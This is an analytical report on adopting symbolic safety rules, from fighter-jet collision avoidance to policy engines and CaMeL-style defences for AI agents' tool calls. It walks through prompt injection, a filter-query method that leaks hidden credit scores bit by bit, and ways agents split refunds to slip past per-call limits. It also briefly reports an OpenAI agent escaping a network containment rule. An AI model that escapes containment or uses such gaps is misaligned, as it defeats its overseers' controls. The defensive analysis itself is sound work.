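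### Which explanations survive

| | Auto GCAS | RSS | NVIDIA's conventional stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guards | A human pilot | Any driving planner | A learned driver |
| Specification effort | High, over many years | Low for following distance, high for all traffic | High, since it is a second driving stack |
| False interventions | Limited by the 1.5-second rule | Depend on the assumed braking | Rate unknown |
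| Who bears the loss | Mostly the Air Force and its pilots | Occupants and other road users, and the carmaker if it is liable | The same |
| Outside pressure | A recommendation, after installation had begun | A certificate for the wider approach | A voluntary rating of the whole car |

Writing the specifications took a lot of effort, but that did not stop any of these projects, so effort alone can't explain why symbolic safety layers were not widely adopted. The effort was easier to justify in these projects, though, because engineers could reuse the result. One recovery manoeuvre served hundreds of nearly identical F-16s, and one braking formula applies to every car on every road. Taiwan's jets are an example of what happens when the work can't be reused, which would often be the case for shields.

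These safety rules reduce capability mainly when they intervene needlessly. Auto GCAS does not restrict the pilot in normal flight, and its designers preferred to risk a late rescue over a false alarm. Mobileye faces the same choice each time it sets an assumed braking limit. Users would probably abandon a shield that cannot tell real danger from harmless situations, even if it reduced performance only slightly on average.

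The brittleness explanation is harder to judge from these cases. Auto GCAS depends on sensors and a map, but if one of them fails, the system disengages and a trained pilot is still flying. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so if its rule layer disengaged, an unverified network would control the car. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore weak evidence of how well a rule layer would handle bad perception in a machine without a pilot.

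The explanation that holds up best is that the organizations that adopted these rules also benefited from them. The Air Force was protecting its own jets and people, and carmakers answer to courts and to buyers who read ratings. Certification adds a private benefit by letting a company sell or fly something it otherwise couldn't. Researchers who train simulated robots get no such benefit from adding a shield. None of the three cases shows a regulator requiring the rule layer, so a mandate doesn't seem necessary.

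Owning the aircraft doesn't guarantee adoption either. The US Navy also pays for its own crashes, yet it did not adopt Auto GCAS when the Air Force did in 2014. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy had yet to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, years after it had begun saving F-16 pilots.

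## Safety rules that were adopted for AI agents' tool calls

The safety rules for jets and cars depend on a model of how the machine moves, but many AI agents act only by calling tools, ordinary software that might search a database, send an email or pay a refund. With function calling, a language model writes each call as a structured record, which another program can check against a written rule before the tool runs.

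The contrast between structured outputs and symbolic safety layers may therefore be overstated. Perhaps safety rules failed to spread only while models produced free text, and took off once their actions became machine-readable. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, come close to this view when they call tool calls "a natural point for deterministic security enforcement". (They are explaining the design of their own rule system, not the history of adoption.)

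### A schema that limits access

OpenAI's example of a search for late deliveries contains a rule of this kind. Its schema lists only the `orders` table and seven columns, so the model can't request a table of customers even if a user's prompt would otherwise lead it to. Anthropic's strict tool use offers a similar guarantee for tool names and inputs.

The limit does not keep customers out of each other's records. The user in the example asks for "my orders", but nothing in the schema identifies the user. The developer could add a field for a customer number, but the model would fill it in and might enter another customer's number. The developer's own program therefore has to add the signed-in customer's identity to every search.

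The schema also leaves filters open, because it fixes the comparison operators but accepts any text as the column and any text or number as the value. Suppose we add a hidden column of credit scores from 300 to 850 to the table, and the program behind the schema runs any filter it receives. The model can't retrieve a score directly, but it can search for order 1042 with a score above 575. If the search returns the order, the score is above 575. Each search can halve the range, so ten are enough to find the exact score.

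A developer could close this gap by also listing the permitted filter columns. OpenAI probably didn't intend the lists as a security measure, since the Python version of the same example also permits the customers and products tables. That difference would matter a great deal if the lists were meant to protect data.

Some useful limits don't fit in a fixed schema. A schema can cap a refund at $500 if the provider supports maximum values, but it can't make the cap depend on the customer's account or today's date unless the developer's program writes a new schema for each request.

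### How a policy engine checks a tool call

A policy engine can use that outside information. This software checks each requested action against written rules, then allows or denies it. Companies used policy engines to control people's access to computer systems long before AI agents existed. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), now sells one for agents as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS developed for deciding who may do what, and that a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them.

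1. The model writes a tool call, such as a refund of $200.
2. The gateway intercepts the call and passes it to the policy engine, along with facts about the signed-in user.
3. The engine finds every rule that matches. A rule either permits or forbids.
4. If at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, the gateway sends the call on to the tool. Otherwise it denies the call.

If $P$ is the set of permit rules and $F$ the set of forbid rules, the decision on a request $r$ is

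$$\mathrm{allow}(r) \iff (\exists\, p \in P : p \text{ matches } r) \;\wedge\; (\nexists\, f \in F : f \text{ matches } r)$$

The order of the rules makes no difference, and an engine with no rules denies everything.

One of AWS's examples permits refunds below $500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The calls in this table are invented.

| Call the model writes | True age of the order | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Decision |
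|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, ordered 30 days ago | 30 days | yes | no | Allow |
| $600, ordered 30 days ago | 30 days | no | no | Deny |
| $200, ordered 120 days ago | 120 days | yes | yes | Deny |
| $200, ordered 30 days ago | 120 days | yes | no | Allow |

The engine can't detect the mistake in the last row because, as with the drone's camera, the rule depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. AWS distinguishes between facts from the user's login, which the model can't alter, and the inputs of the tool call, which the model writes. In AWS's code for this rule, the order date is one of those inputs, so the rule can allow a refund on an old order if the model gets the date wrong or is misled by an attacker. The shop could prevent this by having the refund tool look up the date in the shop's records.

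Cedar also excludes loops and anything that requires memory of earlier requests. This keeps the checks fast and makes the rules easier to analyse, but Cedar checks each call separately, so an agent that may not refund $1,200 at once can refund $400 three times. To enforce its limit of two refunds in 90 days, the shop in the earlier example would need another program to count them.

Denying a call works like a post-shield that replaces the action with doing nothing. AWS also has something close to a pre-shield. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway omits any that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't see them there.

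### Writing and testing the rules

Writing these rules takes far less work than modeling the wind. AWS's software generates the rules' vocabulary from existing tool descriptions, much as OpenAI's libraries generate a schema from a data type. An administrator can state a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar version.

Other software then checks the rules for logical errors. In an example from AWS, a refund rule was meant to cover Gold or Platinum customers, but its author wrote "and" instead of "or". No customer has both tiers, so the rule permits nothing. Another rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, and therefore on every order. The software can also compare two versions of a rule. In one case, an administrator adds a condition that seems to make a rule stricter, but the new version permits the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition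 items, which the old version blocked.

None of this tells the shop whether $500 is the right limit. It does catch some mistakes before they reach a customer.

AWS's opening examples are refunds above the authorised limit, discounts on excluded products and an agent that looks up one customer's data while serving another. The retailer would bear most of the loss in the first two cases and would have to answer to its customers in the third. Companies that buy this product are mainly protecting themselves, as the ownership explanation predicts.

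### Availability and use

AWS announced a preview of the policy engine on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in thirteen of its regions on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A large provider had thus turned explicit rules for agents' actions into an ordinary product, which no provider had done with shields.

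The announcement of the general release doesn't give the number of customers. A news site's summary of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* (2025) reports that developers had downloaded AgentCore's programming kit two million times in five months. This secondhand vendor figure covers the whole service, and AWS published it when it was just introducing the preview of Policy, so it doesn't show how many people use the rules.

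In June 2026 AWS added content checks to the policy engine. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), they help detect prompt injection (an attacker's instructions in text that an agent reads) and the exposure of sensitive data. A rule about tool names and amounts can stop a payment, but it can't recognise an attacker's instruction in an email. AWS evidently expects customers to want both rules and content checks.

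Explicit limits can also fail. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 a network rule failed to contain an OpenAI agent, and that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was neither a rule nor a learned monitor, so it doesn't show which of the two OpenAI trusts more.

### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS also sells formal-logic checks on what a model writes, as opposed to what it does. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) called AWS the "first and only major cloud provider" to build automated reasoning into its generative AI products. This is AWS's own claim, but it shows that the company considered logical rules a selling point.

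A bank might use the checks for an assistant that answers questions about mortgages. Suppose its rules require a down payment of at least 5% (an invented figure). AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a process that would work like this:

1. The bank uploads its rules as a document, and a language model turns them into variables and logical formulas.
2. The bank tests the result with sample questions and answers, and corrects it.
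3. When the assistant tells a customer that 3% is enough, a language model translates that answer into the same variables.
4. Reasoning software proves that the translated answer contradicts the rule, and reports the contradiction.
5. The bank's own program decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

Only the fourth step has the certainty of a proof. If the model in the third step misreads the answer, the software proves something about a statement the assistant never made. The rules can also leave out facts that an answer depends on. AWS warns that the checks might accept the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake. The shop had the same problem with fraudulent refunds.

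AWS released Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (AWS, 2025) gives the accuracy figure in its title but describes no test behind it. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) instead claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Read literally, this is weak evidence of safety, because a check that approved every answer would detect 100% of the correct ones and stop none of the wrong ones. Customers would also need to know what share of wrong answers the checks approve. AWS still advertised up to 99% accuracy in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (AWS, 2026).

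The only evidence of use is a system that the consulting firm PwC worked on with AWS, which checks electricity companies' plans for dealing with power cuts. A PwC executive praised the checks in the launch post.

Specifying the rules also still takes work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a tool that repairs rules that fail the customer's tests, and another for customers who "frequently encounter ambiguous translation results". AWS probably wouldn't have built these tools if customers' documents usually translated into correct logic on the first attempt.

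### What rules cost an agent

AWS's explanation of Cedar doesn't report how many tasks agents complete with and without rules, but researchers have measured this for their own systems. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm.

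One of their tests used SafeAgentBench, a set of household instructions for a robot agent. Some are dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and others are harmless versions of the same task, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. Adding rules cut the share of dangerous instructions the agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. Success on the safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

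The zeros show only that rules can stop dangers their author knows about, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. For example, the pouring rule depends on a list of objects that may get wet. It would block an agent from pouring water on an object missing from the list, even if that object needed watering.

Wang and colleagues' test of a coding agent gives an idea of how often rules raise false alarms. It used RedCode-Exec, which has 30 risky instructions for each of 25 kinds of danger. The category figures add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333 for a person to inspect. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, or about one in six. Every instruction in this test asked for something risky, so the rate in ordinary programming could be quite different. Each false alarm takes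 up someone's attention, and AWS warns that people who have to approve too many actions get tired of checking them.

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind published in 2025, shows how burdensome stricter rules can be. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short Python program that lists the tool calls. The second model reads emails and files but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an amount. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and who may read it, then checks those labels against a written policy before allowing each tool call. An attacker's email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

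In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They ran each of sixteen tasks three times, with no attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

There were only sixteen different tasks, so the margins of error are more than 20 points in each direction. Garby and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own. But both models lost about thirty points, and the researchers cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks on a workplace messaging benchmark without its policies and 8 with them.

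Garby and colleagues say CaMeL's restrictions make many tasks impossible. In three of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and act on its contents, such as by paying a bill. A policy that forbids payments based on untrusted files blocks what the user asked for, so it isn't a sound constraint.

Randori lets the planning model mark chosen data as trusted before it has seen any. In its developers' tests, Randori completed 75% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 with the safety rules on. When they removed the option to mark data as trusted for two other models, the success rate fell by ten to twelve percentage points. The option lets the agent complete more tasks by relaxing the rule, so a false bill in a trusted file could lead to a payment.

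Dividing the work between two models lowers task success even with no policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using five models. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

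Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after they added the exact format of each tool's answer to that tool's description, because a planning model that never sees an answer has to write code to handle it in advance. This is good evidence for part of the view that machine-readable formats opened the way for safety rules, since this safety design would barely have worked without such formats.

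Rules can also be written for each task. Progent uses a language model to draft permissions for each request and revise them as the agent learns more. A logic solver automatically accepts revisions that only remove permissions, but any that add one need approval, as 6% of revisions did on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent and 39.9% without it, and that the agent remained just as useful. If independent tests confirm this, much of the lost usefulness under CaMeL's policies comes from applying the same strict rules to every request.

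### Did machine-readable actions make the difference?

The actions of reinforcement learning agents were machine-readable from the start. A program can read a drone's choice of "north", "east" or "hover" without interpreting it, yet few people used shields, so a structured record of the action can't be enough for adoption. The rules that reached the market in AWS's product concern refund amounts, order quantities and customer tiers, which business software already stores, whereas a drone's software has no such record of the wind.

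AWS's preview came about two and a half years after OpenAI introduced function calling and sixteen months after OpenAI began to enforce schemas. This delay suggests that something else was also missing. The product may have taken time to build, and companies may have had little reason to want it until agents handled real money and private data.

These explanations make different predictions about rules that mainly protect outsiders. A limit on how many strangers an agent may email in a day would be as easy to check as a refund cap, but the company running the agent would lose little without it. If companies adopt both kinds of rule equally often, the format of the actions probably matters most. If they cap refunds but don't limit emails, the better explanation is that they protect themselves first. AWS could settle this by collecting anonymous data on the rules its customers write.

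### Access control or a safety layer

A sceptic could call these rules access control under a new name. Access control checks whether a user may do something, while a shield checks whether an action could lead to an accident, and the two can take quite different information into account.

| Device | Can it stop an action? | What the decision can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's schema limit | Yes | The values in the current call |
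| AWS's policy engine | Yes | The current call and the signed-in user |
| Automated Reasoning checks | No, they only report | The translated answer and the customer's rules |
| AgentSpec | Yes, or it asks the user | The current action and what the agent has done so far |
| CaMeL | Yes | The current call and where its values came from |
| Shield | Yes | The states that the action could lead to |

A refund cap in a policy engine still counts as a symbolic safety layer, because software outside the model enforces it to prevent a loss. The same engine can also reserve discounts for Platinum customers, which has nothing to do with safety. Whether a rule belongs to a safety layer therefore depends on its purpose, while "access control" describes how the rule is enforced. Limiting the term "symbolic safety layer" to devices that predict consequences would make it mean little more than "shield".

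The Automated Reasoning checks don't count as a safety layer on their own because they don't block anything. They could become part of one if the bank's program refused to send any answer that failed them.

CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so they can't naturally express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must be closed before the agent finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, brings tool-call rules closer to shields. Before any tool runs, it translates the agent's whole plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it against rules in temporal logic. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the planning model, which revises the plan. CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than would really happen.

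Nobody has to write a model by hand for this, since the plan is already a program, but the plan covers only the agent's own steps. One rule in *CaMeLoT* allows an agent to disconnect a computer from the network only with approval from the security team. The software can confirm that every path through the plan includes the approval, but it can't determine whether the computer runs the monitors on a hospital ward. To rule out accidents like disconnecting those monitors, someone would have to model the hospital.
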